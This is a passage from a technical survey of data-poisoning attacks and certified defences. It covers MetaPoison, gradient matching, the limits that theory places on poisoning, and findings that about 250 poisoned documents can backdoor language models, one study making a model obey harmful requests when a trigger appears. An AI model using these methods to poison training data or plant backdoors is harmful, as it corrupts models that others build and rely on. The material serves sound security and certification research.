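MetaPoison approximates the average over runs directly. The attacker keeps 24 surrogate models, each at a different stage of training. Each time the attacker updates the poison, they train a copy of each surrogate for two steps on data that include the poison, measure the loss on the target, and average the 24 hypergradients. Each surrogate then trains for one ordinary epoch. When a surrogate reaches the last stage, it restarts from new random parameters.

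Huang and colleagues altered 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 (1%). They changed colour values by at most 8 and also allowed a slight remapping of the colours. Networks trained from scratch on the altered dataset then gave the target the chosen false label in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the architecture and the classes.

The attack was ineffective with a single surrogate, and its success rate levelled off at around 24 surrogates. Simulating more training steps made much less difference. Two to nine steps gave about the same result, and twelve did slightly better. So for this attack, covering many possible training runs mattered more than simulating one run for longer.

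Restarting the surrogates from new random parameters has a less certain benefit. It raised the success rate from 51% to 60%, which Huang and his co-authors call a significant improvement. If each figure comes from 100 victims, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

The poison also worked on some architectures that the attacker had not simulated. Poison made with ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on two quite different networks, one of them VGG13, but poison made with VGG13 did much worse on ResNet20. The attack succeeded more than 15% of the time on Google's Cloud AutoML, which hides its architecture and training method, when 0.5% of the training data was poisoned.

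### Simulating the victim's augmentation

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) estimates that MetaPoison requires about 8,900 epochs of training, or roughly 44 full training runs of its victim models. The attack in *Witches' Brew* uses gradient matching, which needs only one trained clean model, and adds three techniques. To reduce the risk of a poor local optimum, the attacker repeats the search from eight random starts and keeps the poison set whose gradient is best aligned with the attacker's. The other two techniques address uncertainty about the victim. The attacker randomly flips, shifts and crops the poisoned images at every step and differentiates through those changes, and can also average over several surrogate models.

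Geiping and his co-authors tested how much augmentation matters by poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10, with colour changes of up to 16. They used ten targets and trained eight new ResNet-18 victims for each.

| Attacker simulates augmentation | Victim uses augmentation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100% |
| No | Yes | 32.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 91.25% |

The attacker prepared the poison in the same way for the first two rows, so the drop of 67.5 points comes from the victim's training. The standard errors are 12 points for the second row and 6 for the third, small enough to leave no real doubt about the effect. The attack worked in the first row even though all the victims had new random starting parameters. MetaPoison needed many surrogates to handle that variation, while gradient matching needed only one. Poisoned gradients that point the right way at one set of parameters seem to remain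 useful at many others.

The next table gives the attack's success rates, in per cent, when it was transferred between architectures on the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, with 1% poison and colour changes of up to 8.

| Surrogate models | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNetV2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45 | 36 | 8 |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55 | 37 | 7 |
| Two of each architecture | 49 | 38 | 35 |

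(Schwarzschild and his co-authors measured 25% instead of 36% for MobileNetV2 in the first row.)

Adding more copies of ResNet-18 to the ensemble helped against ResNet-18 but not against VGG11. Averaging therefore protects the attacker only against the kinds of variation that the simulated runs include. The mixed ensemble did much better on VGG11, but it contained all three victim architectures, so we can't tell from this result how the attack would do against an architecture the attacker had not anticipated.

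Geiping and colleagues also attacked ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. With 0.05% poison and colour changes of up to 8, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. Preparing a poison set took less than four hours on one graphics processor. Against Cloud AutoML, with 0.1% poison and changes of up to 32, the false label was the top answer in one of five runs and among the top five in all of them.

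### Optimising for an unfavourable victim

Longer training can weaken the same attack. *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) repeated gradient matching on ResNet-18 with 1% poison and a colour limit of 16. The attack succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 90% in an equivalent test by Geiping and his co-authors. The paper attributes the difference to training time, since its victims trained for 160 epochs and Geiping's for 40.

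Their remedy is to optimise for a bad case instead of an average one. Ideally, the attacker would look at every model that fits the poisoned data well, find the one on which the attack works worst, and improve the poison for that model. This is impractical, so the attacker searches only near the parameters of one surrogate:

minimise over P the largest value of Q(ŵ + v) for any v no longer than ρ.

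Here Q is the loss on the target with its false label. Suppose one poison set gives Q = 0.1 at the surrogate's parameters but Q = 2 a short distance away, while another gives 0.3 and 0.4 at the same two points. An attacker using an ordinary attack would choose the first set, and one using the sharpness-aware attack would choose the second. In practice, the sharpness-aware attacker moves the surrogate's parameters a distance ρ in the direction that increases Q fastest, and then does gradient matching from there. The researchers set ρ to 0.05, and the extra step adds little computation.

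He and his co-authors tested it on CIFAR-10 with a poison share λ of 1% (they call this share ε). The victims had the same architecture as the surrogate but new random starting parameters.

| Largest colour change | Gradient matching | With the sharpness-aware objective |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 72.9% | 80.1% |
| 8 | 35.4% | 48.4% |
| 4 | 10.3% | 16.7% |

Most standard errors are around 3 points, so the 13-point gain at a limit of 8 is fairly convincing, while the 7-point gain at a limit of 16 could be partly due to chance.

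The reason the method works is less clear. A network trained from another random start usually ends up much further than 0.05 from the surrogate, so the search doesn't cover the models the victim is likely to produce. With gradient matching, the surrogate has also trained only on clean data. The argument about the worst retrained model therefore motivates the method, but the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

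Those experiments also show that the method does not solve the problem of an unknown architecture. At a limit of 16, it raised the success rate from 42.9% to 47.6% on VGG11 and from 36.2% to 41.5% on a vision transformer. The gains were similar on every architecture, so the drop from ResNet-18 to VGG11 stayed about the same, at 33 points compared with 30 before.

A difference between the simulation and the victim's training can even help the attacker. Ordinary gradient matching succeeded 82.4% of the time when the victim used Cut-Out, which blanks out a random patch of each training image. It succeeded only 58.4% of the time when the victim used Mix-Up, which blends pairs of images and their labels.

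Like MetaPoison, the 2025 attack by Engstrom and colleagues accounts for many possible training runs, because the attacker trains a new model at every step of the search.

### Bad search or wrong victim?

An attacker can distinguish overfitting from other causes of failure by testing the finished poison on new simulated training runs. If the poison does a lot of damage in the run used for the search but little in new ones, it has overfitted to that run. If it does little damage even in the original run, the cause is something else, such as a poor local optimum, an inaccurate gradient or an unreachable target. If it works in new runs with the same settings but not on the victim, the attacker has probably guessed the victim's settings wrongly.

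This comparison requires complete training runs, because the loss that the attacker minimises during the search may not reflect the poison's effect on a fully trained victim. MetaPoison minimises the loss on the target after only two training steps with the poison. In one test, this loss stopped improving after about 25 updates and never fell far enough for the surrogates to misclassify the target on average. Yet the poison's effect on fully trained victims kept growing for up to 200 updates, because its small effects at each training step add up over a whole run.

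Huang and colleagues also compared how much the attacker's search and the victim's training affect the outcome. They ran the search six times with different random seeds, each time altering 500 dog photographs to make the victim classify one particular bird as a dog. They then trained 300 victims on each poison set. The spread of losses on the bird was almost identical for all six sets, and about half of the victims misclassified it in each case. The random choices in the victim's training therefore mattered far more than those in the attacker's search.

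The six searches agreed with one another, but they all missed a better poison set of the same size. Huang and his co-authors showed this by optimising 5,000 poisoned images together and then using only 500 of them, made from the same dog photographs as before. These worked better than the 500 images optimised on their own. The attack was therefore limited by its search as well as by the randomness of the victim's training.

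## How does success depend on the number of poisoned samples?

An attacker with a larger poison set has more attacks to choose from, but also more variables to optimise. The best possible attack is usually stronger, but the search may find a weaker attack than it would with fewer poisoned samples.

The example of a line through the origin shows both effects. An attacker with two points can match the best single-point attack by leaving the second point at x = 0, where it has no influence, and the best pair does more damage. But if both points start between 0 and 1, gradient ascent moves them to 0.37 and stops at a clean loss of 0.13, less than a tenth of the damage that one well-placed point can do.

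Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, prove a general version of the first effect for strongly convex losses. The highest error that poison can cause never falls as the allowed poisoning ratio rises, provided that the attacker may submit ordinary clean samples, or that the set of models is convex and, for every model, some allowed samples leave it unchanged. They suggest using this result to check attacks, since an attack that does less damage with more poison isn't optimal. The local search by Costa and colleagues on stock-index data would fail this check, because it reduced accuracy by less as ε rose from 5% to 20%. One likely reason is that the search maximised the loss instead of the error rate.

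### Diminishing returns

Extra poison usually helps an attack less and less. Against ResNet-18, gradient cancelling at ε = 3% did three quarters of the damage it did at ε = 100%. This is probably because the attack aimed at the same target parameters at every ratio, so more poison mainly brought the damage closer to what those parameters would cause. Dilution doesn't explain the small gain, because the poison has far more weight in training at the higher ratio.

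The same amount of poison can also do very different damage on different datasets. Suya, Zhang and colleagues ran four attacks on linear support vector machines at ε = 3% and recorded the highest error that any of them caused. That error was 2.4 percentage points above the clean error on images of the digits 1 and 7, and 31.9 points above it on the Enron emails. The four attacks did about equally well in most cases, so the difference is less likely to be due to a poor search.

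They point instead to how far out a poisoned sample can lie relative to the distance between the two classes. Along the direction the clean model uses to separate the classes, the distance between class averages was 23% of the allowed range for the digits, but only 1% for Enron. A single poisoned email can therefore shift the boundary much more than a single poisoned digit. This is a correlation across seven datasets, though their theory for simple distributions predicts the same pattern.

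### Poisoned samples that do little

In a targeted attack on a deep network, most of the poisoned samples may be unnecessary. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) searched 500 CIFAR-10 images poisoned by gradient matching (1% of the training set) for the smallest group that still made the attack succeed, trying different combinations. About 40 images (8%) were enough, and the attack failed without them. An even smaller group may exist, because there are far too many combinations of 500 images to test them all.

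Yang and colleagues attribute this to the limit on how much each image may change. A useful poisoned image must produce nearly the same gradient as the target image with its false label. When the victim trains every layer, this gradient has so many entries that small changes to most images can't reproduce it. The exceptions are images near a sharp bend in the loss, where a small change has a large effect on the gradient.

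The task is easier when the victim trains only the last layer, because the gradient then has far fewer entries. With an attack designed for that setting, about 90% of the poisoned images were effective.

Yang and colleagues built a defence on this idea, and its results offer some support for it. They found that the effective images have unusual gradients, so the defence repeatedly drops images whose gradients are unlike any others in their class. One version reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to 2.3%, while test accuracy fell from 94.95% to 92.50%. The defence also drops some clean images, so these results don't confirm the figure of 8%.

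If the attacker picks the images to alter at random, a larger poison set helps partly because it contains more usable images. Suppose that 8% of images are usable and the attack needs 30 of them. An attacker who alters 500 images will have enough about 96% of the time, compared with only about 12% for one who alters 300. The success rate can therefore rise steeply with the size of the poison set even though most samples do nothing. An attacker who can identify the usable images in advance needs to alter far fewer.

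Poisoned data can vary just as much in usefulness outside image classification. In *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, Fernandes, Cecílio and colleagues (2026) altered the recorded signals of a simulated motor to mislead an eavesdropper training a model of the motor. When they kept only the largest changes, in some tests just a quarter of all the changes, the poisoning lost hardly any of its effect.

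### Two points and many copies

The KKT attack relies on a theorem by Koh and colleagues that two distinct poisoned points are enough against a linear classifier with two classes.

Suppose the poison set contains positive samples at (1, 0) and (3, 2), both inside the margin, where the gradient is −x. Their gradients add up to (−4, −2), the same as the gradients of two copies of their average, (2, 1). Samples outside the margin have no gradient. The attacker can therefore replace each positive sample inside the margin with the average of those samples, drop the ones outside, and do the same for the negative samples. The total gradient at the trained parameters stays the same, so training still ends there. The average is always an allowed sample if the only limit is a range of pixel values, but it may not be if word counts must be whole numbers.

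Suya, Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a case where they could calculate the best attack exactly. The clean data were two classes of numbers, each normally distributed with the same spread, and the victim could choose only the position and direction of the boundary. The best attack puts all the poison at one or both ends of the allowed range and labels each point as the class from the opposite side.

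Using few distinct points greatly reduces the number of variables to optimise. At ε = 3%, an attack on the 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7 uses 390 poisoned images with 784 pixels each, or about 306,000 variables. If those 390 are copies of two distinct images, there are 1,568 variables. But the attacker may need more distinct samples when there are more classes, as the reachability results for logistic regression showed.

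Duplicates still count toward the poisoning budget, because every sample counts equally in the average loss. In the earlier example with one weight and features between −1 and 1, the attacker needed only one distinct poisoned sample, at −1, but had to include about 1,010 copies of it for every 1,000 clean samples to reach w = −0.01.

Deleting exact duplicates would stop this attack, but the attacker could vary each copy slightly. Keeping the copies close together can even help them get past a filter. Koh and colleagues found that some anomaly detectors miss poisoned points that lie near one another, because each point's close neighbours make it look normal.

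### A share that no learner can withstand

For worst-case data, learning theory implies that an attacker needs ten times as much poison if the victim collects ten times as much clean data.

Kearns and Li introduced a model in which each training sample has a fixed chance of coming from an adversary, who may choose both its features and its label. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* states that if that chance is e/(1 + e) or more, no algorithm can guarantee an error as low as e, however many samples it has. For an error of 10%, this limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%.

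To see why, suppose that 10% of all emails are of one kind, and that only the training labels indicate whether this kind is spam. Among 10,000 clean emails, 1,000 are of this kind and have the correct label. The attacker adds 1,000 more with the opposite label, so λ is 9.1% and ε is 10%. The victim now has 1,000 examples with each label, and would have exactly the same data if the opposite label were the correct one. No algorithm can do better than guessing, and a wrong guess gives an error of 10%. With 10 million clean emails, the same attack would take a million poisoned ones.

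Because such a distribution exists, the theorem rules out a general guarantee for the victim. It doesn't imply that 9.1% poison will cause a 10% error on any particular dataset. In real mail, similar emails provide information about one another, and the attacker may not find a group of emails that is both common enough and isolated enough.

An attacker below the limit can still slow learning. If the share of poisoned samples is below e/(1 + e) by an amount Δ, the number of samples a learner needs grows at least in proportion to e/Δ² as Δ shrinks. Halving Δ therefore means the learner needs about four times as much data.

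The adversary's freedom to choose the samples matters a great deal. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) contrasts adversarial noise with random label errors. Many efficient algorithms can be modified to reach any desired accuracy when labels are flipped at random, as long as fewer than half are flipped. When an adversary controls the noise, the fraction of noisy samples is essentially a lower limit on the error.

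### The lethal dose conjecture

A targeted attacker can succeed with a much smaller share of poisoned samples, because they only need to make the correct label of one input uncertain. Suppose the most data-efficient learner needs n clean samples to classify that input correctly. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that with N training samples, no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor.

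If a training set of a million samples (N) contains 1,000 equally common inputs with unrelated labels, each input appears about 1,000 times. An attacker who relabels 500 copies of one input, only 0.05% of the training set, leaves the victim with an even split between two labels and no way to tell which is correct. A learner needs on the order of 1,000 clean samples (n) to have a good chance of seeing this input at all, so N/n is also about 1,000.

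Intuitively, if a learner needs n samples to learn a task and 1 in n samples is poisoned, a random group of n samples contains one poisoned sample on average.

Wang, Levine and Feizi prove this scaling for unrelated inputs, as in the example, and for a task in which the learner can already sort inputs into groups and only has to learn each group's label. They assume that the attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can both add and remove samples. They also restrict the learners. For example, swapping two labels throughout the training data must also swap them in the learner's predictions. This excludes a learner that has the correct answers built in and ignores the data.

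Their result for the third case, classes that follow normal distributions, is less complete. Let Δ measure how different two distributions are, from 0 for identical ones to 1 for ones that never overlap. For a fixed number of classes, they show that a learner needs at least about 1/Δ samples and that an attacker can succeed by altering a share of about Δ. But telling two similar normal distributions apart takes about 1/Δ² samples. If Δ = 0.01, the learner needs around 10,000 samples, ignoring constant factors, and the lethal share under the conjecture is about 0.01%. The attack in the proof alters about 1%, so the proof falls well short of the conjecture when the classes are hard to tell apart.

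Suya, Zhang and colleagues object that the rule can greatly overestimate the power of attackers who can only add samples and want to lower overall accuracy. They also point out that n is usually unknown for real tasks.

For a fixed n, the lethal dose is a constant fraction of the training set, so the number of poisoned samples needed grows with N. But the conjecture is about the most poisoned samples any defence could tolerate, and an attack on a model trained without a defence may need far fewer.

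### 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether backdooring a language model takes more poisoned samples as the training set grows. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, so the training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They trained each combination of model size and training set size with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each, which gave 72 models in total.

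Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers measured this using perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at each step. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

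The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 for every model size by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about equally well even though this share fell by a factor of more than 20.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a trained model to a task. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German when a trigger appeared, using 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples in total. In each case the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples. A curve they fitted to these results implies that a hundredfold increase in data raises the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% success by about 17%. They warn that other formulas could fit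 equally well.

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned samples again mattered far more than the amount of ordinary data. But for every poisoned sample, they included one harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. Only the number of harmless instructions varied independently, so the experiment doesn't show how well the attack would work if the training data contained far more refusals.

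The researchers wrote or generated all of these poisoned samples to directly demonstrate the behaviour they wanted, without using gradient search. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether hypergradients are useful, but they show that an attacker with this kind of goal may not need them.

### Why a count can be enough for a backdoor

A likely explanation is that clean data barely counteract a backdoor. If the trigger never appears in clean text, training on that text doesn't teach the model how to respond to the trigger.

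If a model has a separate weight for the trigger, clean samples have zero gradient for that weight because they don't contain the trigger. Suppose the victim goes through the data once and each poisoned sample raises the weight by up to 0.01. Then 250 poisoned samples raise it by up to 2.5, whether the victim also trains on a million clean samples or a hundred million. The poisoned share of the data falls as the dataset grows, but the number of training steps rises in proportion.

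This simple model also predicts that a higher learning rate (a larger step size) should reduce the number of poisoned samples needed. Souly and colleagues found this in GPT-3.5-turbo, where raising the learning rate by a factor of 16 lowered the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. The reduction is smaller than the simple model predicts, which isn't surprising, because a real language model has no separate trigger weight. The parameters that respond to the trigger also process other text, so clean training can gradually weaken the backdoor.

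Souly and colleagues also found that continued training on clean data weakened the backdoors, though at very different speeds. Data that directly contradicted the backdoor worked quickly. After they poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German, fine-tuning it on 100 German questions with English answers reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%.

An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy faces much more resistance, because every clean sample teaches the model to do what the attacker wants to prevent. Suya, Zhang and colleagues prove a limit for linear classifiers that makes this concrete. With hinge loss and no penalty on large weights, the error after poisoning is at most

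(average clean loss of the clean model) + ε × (highest loss of the clean model on any allowed sample).

The victim could always keep the clean model, so training must reach a total loss no higher than that model's. Hinge loss is at least 1 for every misclassified sample, so a low loss on the clean data means a low error.

Suppose the average clean loss is 0.02 and the highest possible loss is 5. With 30 poisoned samples and 1,000 clean ones, the error can't exceed 17%. With the same 30 poisoned samples and 100,000 clean ones, the limit falls to about 2.2%. A fixed number of poisoned samples therefore becomes harmless as the number of clean samples grows, provided the allowed samples stay within the same bounds.

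The choice of trigger determines how strongly clean data counteract a backdoor. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, found that the success of backdoors in linear regression rises in proportion to the poisoned share of the data at first and then levels off. They saw similar curves for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. In their theory, clean samples vary at random in the same direction as the trigger, so they counteract the backdoor. This may explain why their findings seem to conflict with the language-model results.

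A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let a be the strength of the trigger, and s² the variance of the clean data in the trigger's direction. If 0 means undecided and 1 is the attacker's label, the model's average output on a triggered input is

a²λ / (s² + a²λ).

Granziol and Flynn set s² to 1 and give a formula whose result is twice as large, but their formula can't be right for very strong triggers because its result approaches 2 when the label is 1. With a = 10 and λ = 0.1%, the output is 0.09 if s² = 1, but 0.91 if s² = 0.01. If the clean data don't vary in that direction, the output is 1 for any positive λ.

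### What later work questions

The finding about 250 documents may not extend to more complicated behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the attack only made models output gibberish, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading ones. It argues that the result makes training-data poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex policy for stealing data. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents.

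*PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning the fine-tuning data of language models, tests a wider range of behaviours on 12 openly available models. With 1% poison, attacks on 11 of the 12 models succeeded more than 70% of the time in each model's most vulnerable configuration. The design of the poison, including the length of the poisoned outputs, affected success more than model size did. This suggests no single number of samples will apply to all backdoors. But the benchmark kept the share of poisoned samples at 1%, apart from a preliminary test at 2%, so it can't show whether the share or the number of poisoned samples matters for these behaviours.

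## What does a failed attack prove about a model's security?

An attack that lowers a model's accuracy by 5 points proves that an attacker with the same budget can do at least that much damage, but the best attack might lower it by 50. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that the model is secure. Proving that requires a certificate, which guarantees that no attack within a stated budget can do more than a stated amount of damage.

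A global solver can produce both the lower and upper limits for logistic regression, but the gap between them is often wide because the attack is weak, the upper limit is loose, or both. Other methods get tighter limits by using conditions that the victim's training procedure must satisfy.

### An upper limit and an attack from one calculation

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, study a victim that discards outliers and then trains a linear classifier with a convex loss. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data, so the trained model's total can't exceed that of any other model w. Divided by the number of clean samples, the total loss of w is at most

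U(w) = L(C, w) + ε × (largest loss of w on any allowed sample).

Since losses are never negative, the trained model's clean loss can't exceed U(w) either. The error limit for linear classifiers in the previous section is U for the clean model, which came to 0.02 + 3% × 5 = 17% in the example. A model with less extreme predictions might have an average clean loss of 0.04 but a largest possible loss of only 2, which would lower the limit to 0.04 + 3% × 2 = 10%. Every model gives a valid limit, so the researchers look for the model with the lowest U.

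The algorithm starts with all weights at zero and runs one round for each poisoned sample in the budget. In each round, it finds the allowed sample on which the current model has the highest loss, records U, and moves the model a small step in the direction that lowers U. The lowest recorded U is the upper limit, and the samples found form a candidate attack, often called the min-max attack.

This avoids the local optima that trap gradient ascent, because U is convex in the model's parameters and the attack doesn't have to move the poisoned samples in small steps. For hinge loss, a standard solver finds the worst sample directly in each round. Steinhardt and his co-authors prove that the gap between the upper limit and the total loss caused by the attack shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

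However, the total includes the loss on the poison. In the earlier one-weight model, every signed clean sample equals 1, allowed features lie between −1 and 1, and the victim uses hinge loss. At ε = 3%, U has its minimum of 0.06 at w = 1. The attack puts all its samples at −1, and training then produces w = 1 with a total loss of 0.06. The two limits are equal even though the clean loss is zero and the attack has done no damage.

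The certificate also assumes that test loss is close to clean training loss and that the filter doesn't remove clean samples that matter to the model. The method needs the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for testing defences during design, not for guaranteeing the performance of a deployed model. It doesn't cover neural networks, because an attacker might steer their non-convex training into a bad local minimum, where the total loss could exceed U.

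### Four datasets and two kinds of filter

Steinhardt and his co-authors first gave the victim an idealised filter that knows the true average of each class and discards samples too far from it. They trained support vector machines on images of the digits 1 and 7 and on Dogfish. Even at ε = 30%, no attack they tried raised the test error above 4%, and the certified upper limits on that error were 7% for the digits and 10% for Dogfish. So the attacks failed here because little damage was possible. Gradient ascent did worse than the min-max attack and seemed to get stuck in local optima. Copying clean samples and flipping their labels did even worse.

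The same kind of filter barely protected a classifier of film reviews. At ε = 3%, the min-max attack raised the classifier's error from 12% to 23%. Many of the reviews' features are irrelevant, which gives an attacker many ways to poison the data without being filtered out. For both the reviews and the Enron emails, the upper limit on the damage was well above what the attack achieved, partly because word features must be whole numbers.

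A real victim has to estimate the class averages from data that include the poison. The attacker can therefore shift the averages and place samples where the idealised filter would have rejected them. At ε = 30%, this raised the error from about 1% on both datasets to 40% on the digits and 22% on Dogfish. The certificate for the idealised filter was correct, but no real victim can use that filter. At ε = 5% or less, the digits remained safe even with the realistic filter.

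### Certificates by majority vote

Neural networks can be certified without analysing their training. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into k parts, trains a separate classifier on each, and combines their predictions by vote. It assigns each sample to a part using a fixed function of that sample's content alone, such as the sum of its pixel values. Adding or removing one sample therefore changes only one part and at most one vote.

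Suppose nine classifiers vote on a photograph, seven for "cat" and two for "dog". Each poisoned sample can turn at most one cat vote into a dog vote, so after two the vote is still at least 5 to 4 for "cat", and reversing the result takes a third. The prediction is therefore certified against two additions or removals. Altering an existing sample counts as two changes, because it may remove the old version from one part of the training data and add the new version to another.

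The argument holds for any learner whose result depends only on its own part of the data, so the victim must fix the random seeds and the order of the samples. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the argument also covers backdoors, provided the trigger does not fool the ensemble before any poisoning.

Splitting the data lowers accuracy, since each classifier trains on only 1/k of it. The table gives results on handwritten digits, small photographs and German traffic signs. The certified budget is the number of additions or removals at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

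| Dataset | Classifiers | Accuracy of one classifier | Clean accuracy of the vote | Certified budget | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 | 0.75% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 | 0.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 | 0.010% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 | 0.051% |
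| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 | 0.010% |

With k classifiers, the certified budget cannot exceed k/2. Using more classifiers raises this limit, but with 250 classifiers on CIFAR-10, each trains on only about 200 photographs, and they disagree so much that the certified budget falls.

If only the labels are untrusted, every classifier can use features learned from all the unlabelled images. With this approach, Levine and Feizi certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 changed labels, with a clean accuracy of 89.02%. This strong guarantee covers label flipping but not poisoned pixels.

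These certificates understate a model's robustness to indiscriminate attacks. They assume the attacker can choose a new poison set for every test image, whereas a real attacker needs one set that works on many images. They also assume that one poisoned sample is always enough to change a classifier's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) looks for the exact number of label changes that an ensemble can withstand, rather than a lower bound.

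A general defence much better than partition voting may not exist. If Wang and colleagues' lethal dose conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible protection. The small budgets on CIFAR-10 would then partly reflect how many images a network needs to learn the task.

### Following every possible training run

In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) certify a single model without changing how it makes predictions. They track a lower and an upper limit for every parameter, which are equal before training. At each step, they calculate a range that contains every gradient the attacker could cause, given the poison allowed in the current batch and any parameters within the current limits. They widen the limits to include every possible result of the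 step. If the model predicts the correct class for all parameters within the final limits, no allowed poison set can change that prediction.

If the attacker may submit arbitrary samples, the victim also has to cap the size of each sample's gradient. Otherwise a single sample could move the parameters without limit.

The ranges tend to grow much faster than the attacker's real influence. In the earlier example of a model that estimates the average of 100 numbers, an attacker who can raise or lower one number by up to 1 can vary the average over a range of 0.02. With a step size of 0.1, each training step moves the model a tenth of the way to the average, so two runs that have drifted apart move closer together. The method does not account for this, because it calculates the lowest possible result by starting from the lowest possible parameter and subtracting the gradient that belongs to the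 highest.

| Training steps | True range of the parameter | Calculated range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 276 |

After 100 steps, the calculated range is still valid but too wide to be useful. In neural networks, the range widens further because the method assumes the worst poison for each parameter separately, although no single poison set could be the worst for all of them. Sosnin and colleagues therefore often need larger batches or fewer epochs than usual to get a meaningful guarantee.

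They obtained some guarantees against large amounts of poisoning. In one test, they taught a classifier of retinal scans to recognise a rare eye disease by training only its last layer. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half of them showing the disease. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the model's accuracy before this extra training until about 600 labels per batch could be wrong. Training one layer is much easier to certify than training a whole network. In their comparison on handwritten digits with flipped labels, partition voting never did worse than their method, though it needed 3,000 models.

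### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made certificates more exact and extended them to more kinds of attack. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test in one optimisation problem. Any valid solution is an attack and any upper bound from the solver is a certificate, so if the solver finishes, it gives the exact worst case for one random seed and one order of the data.

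Within one hour, the solver could finish only for attacks that changed at most five of 100 training labels, against a linear model with nine features. Earlier methods that track parameter ranges guaranteed only 0% accuracy in all the settings tested. The two limits can also improve separately. On a flower dataset, tighter constraints lowered the upper limit faster but hardly improved the attack, while a local search that retrained the model on many candidate poison sets quickly found strong attacks.

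*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) proves that determining how many label changes a prediction can withstand is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers. Computing the exact number may therefore always be slow in the worst case, so the paper gives lower and upper bounds instead. The proof applies to an actual poisoning problem, unlike the general results on bilevel problems that many papers cite, but it covers only label-changing attacks.

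Another family of certificates relies on randomness. The victim trains many models on random subsets of the data with added noise and averages their predictions, so a few poisoned samples can shift the average only slightly. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) lets the user set separate limits on the number of poisoned samples, the size of the changes to features and labels, and the change to the test input. This suits clean-label attacks, which usually alter images only slightly. Partition voting's guarantee is no stronger when the changes are small. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) improves the guarantees for training with capped and noisy gradients, which likewise limit each sample's influence.

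Partition voting still substantially reduces accuracy when data are scarce. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), splitting the labels of a network's nodes into 100 parts without further measures reduced clean accuracy to just over 20%. When the attacker could change both labels and connections, the researchers could typically use only about ten parts, which limits the certified budget to five changes.

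### How far the proofs are from the attacks

On CIFAR-10, a vote certificate with a budget of nine additions or removals covers only four altered photographs, because each alteration counts as one removal and one addition. It therefore guarantees nothing against Engstrom and colleagues' 2025 attack, which altered 1,000 photographs, or a typical targeted attack, which alters 500. Even the 40 effective images that Yang and colleagues picked out of such a set are ten times as many as the certificate covers.

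The difference is smaller for handwritten digits. The certificate covers 509 changes, more than the 200 poisoned images in the attack by Li and colleagues. But it guarantees only that half of the test images will be classified correctly, which may be far below the accuracy that remained after the attack.

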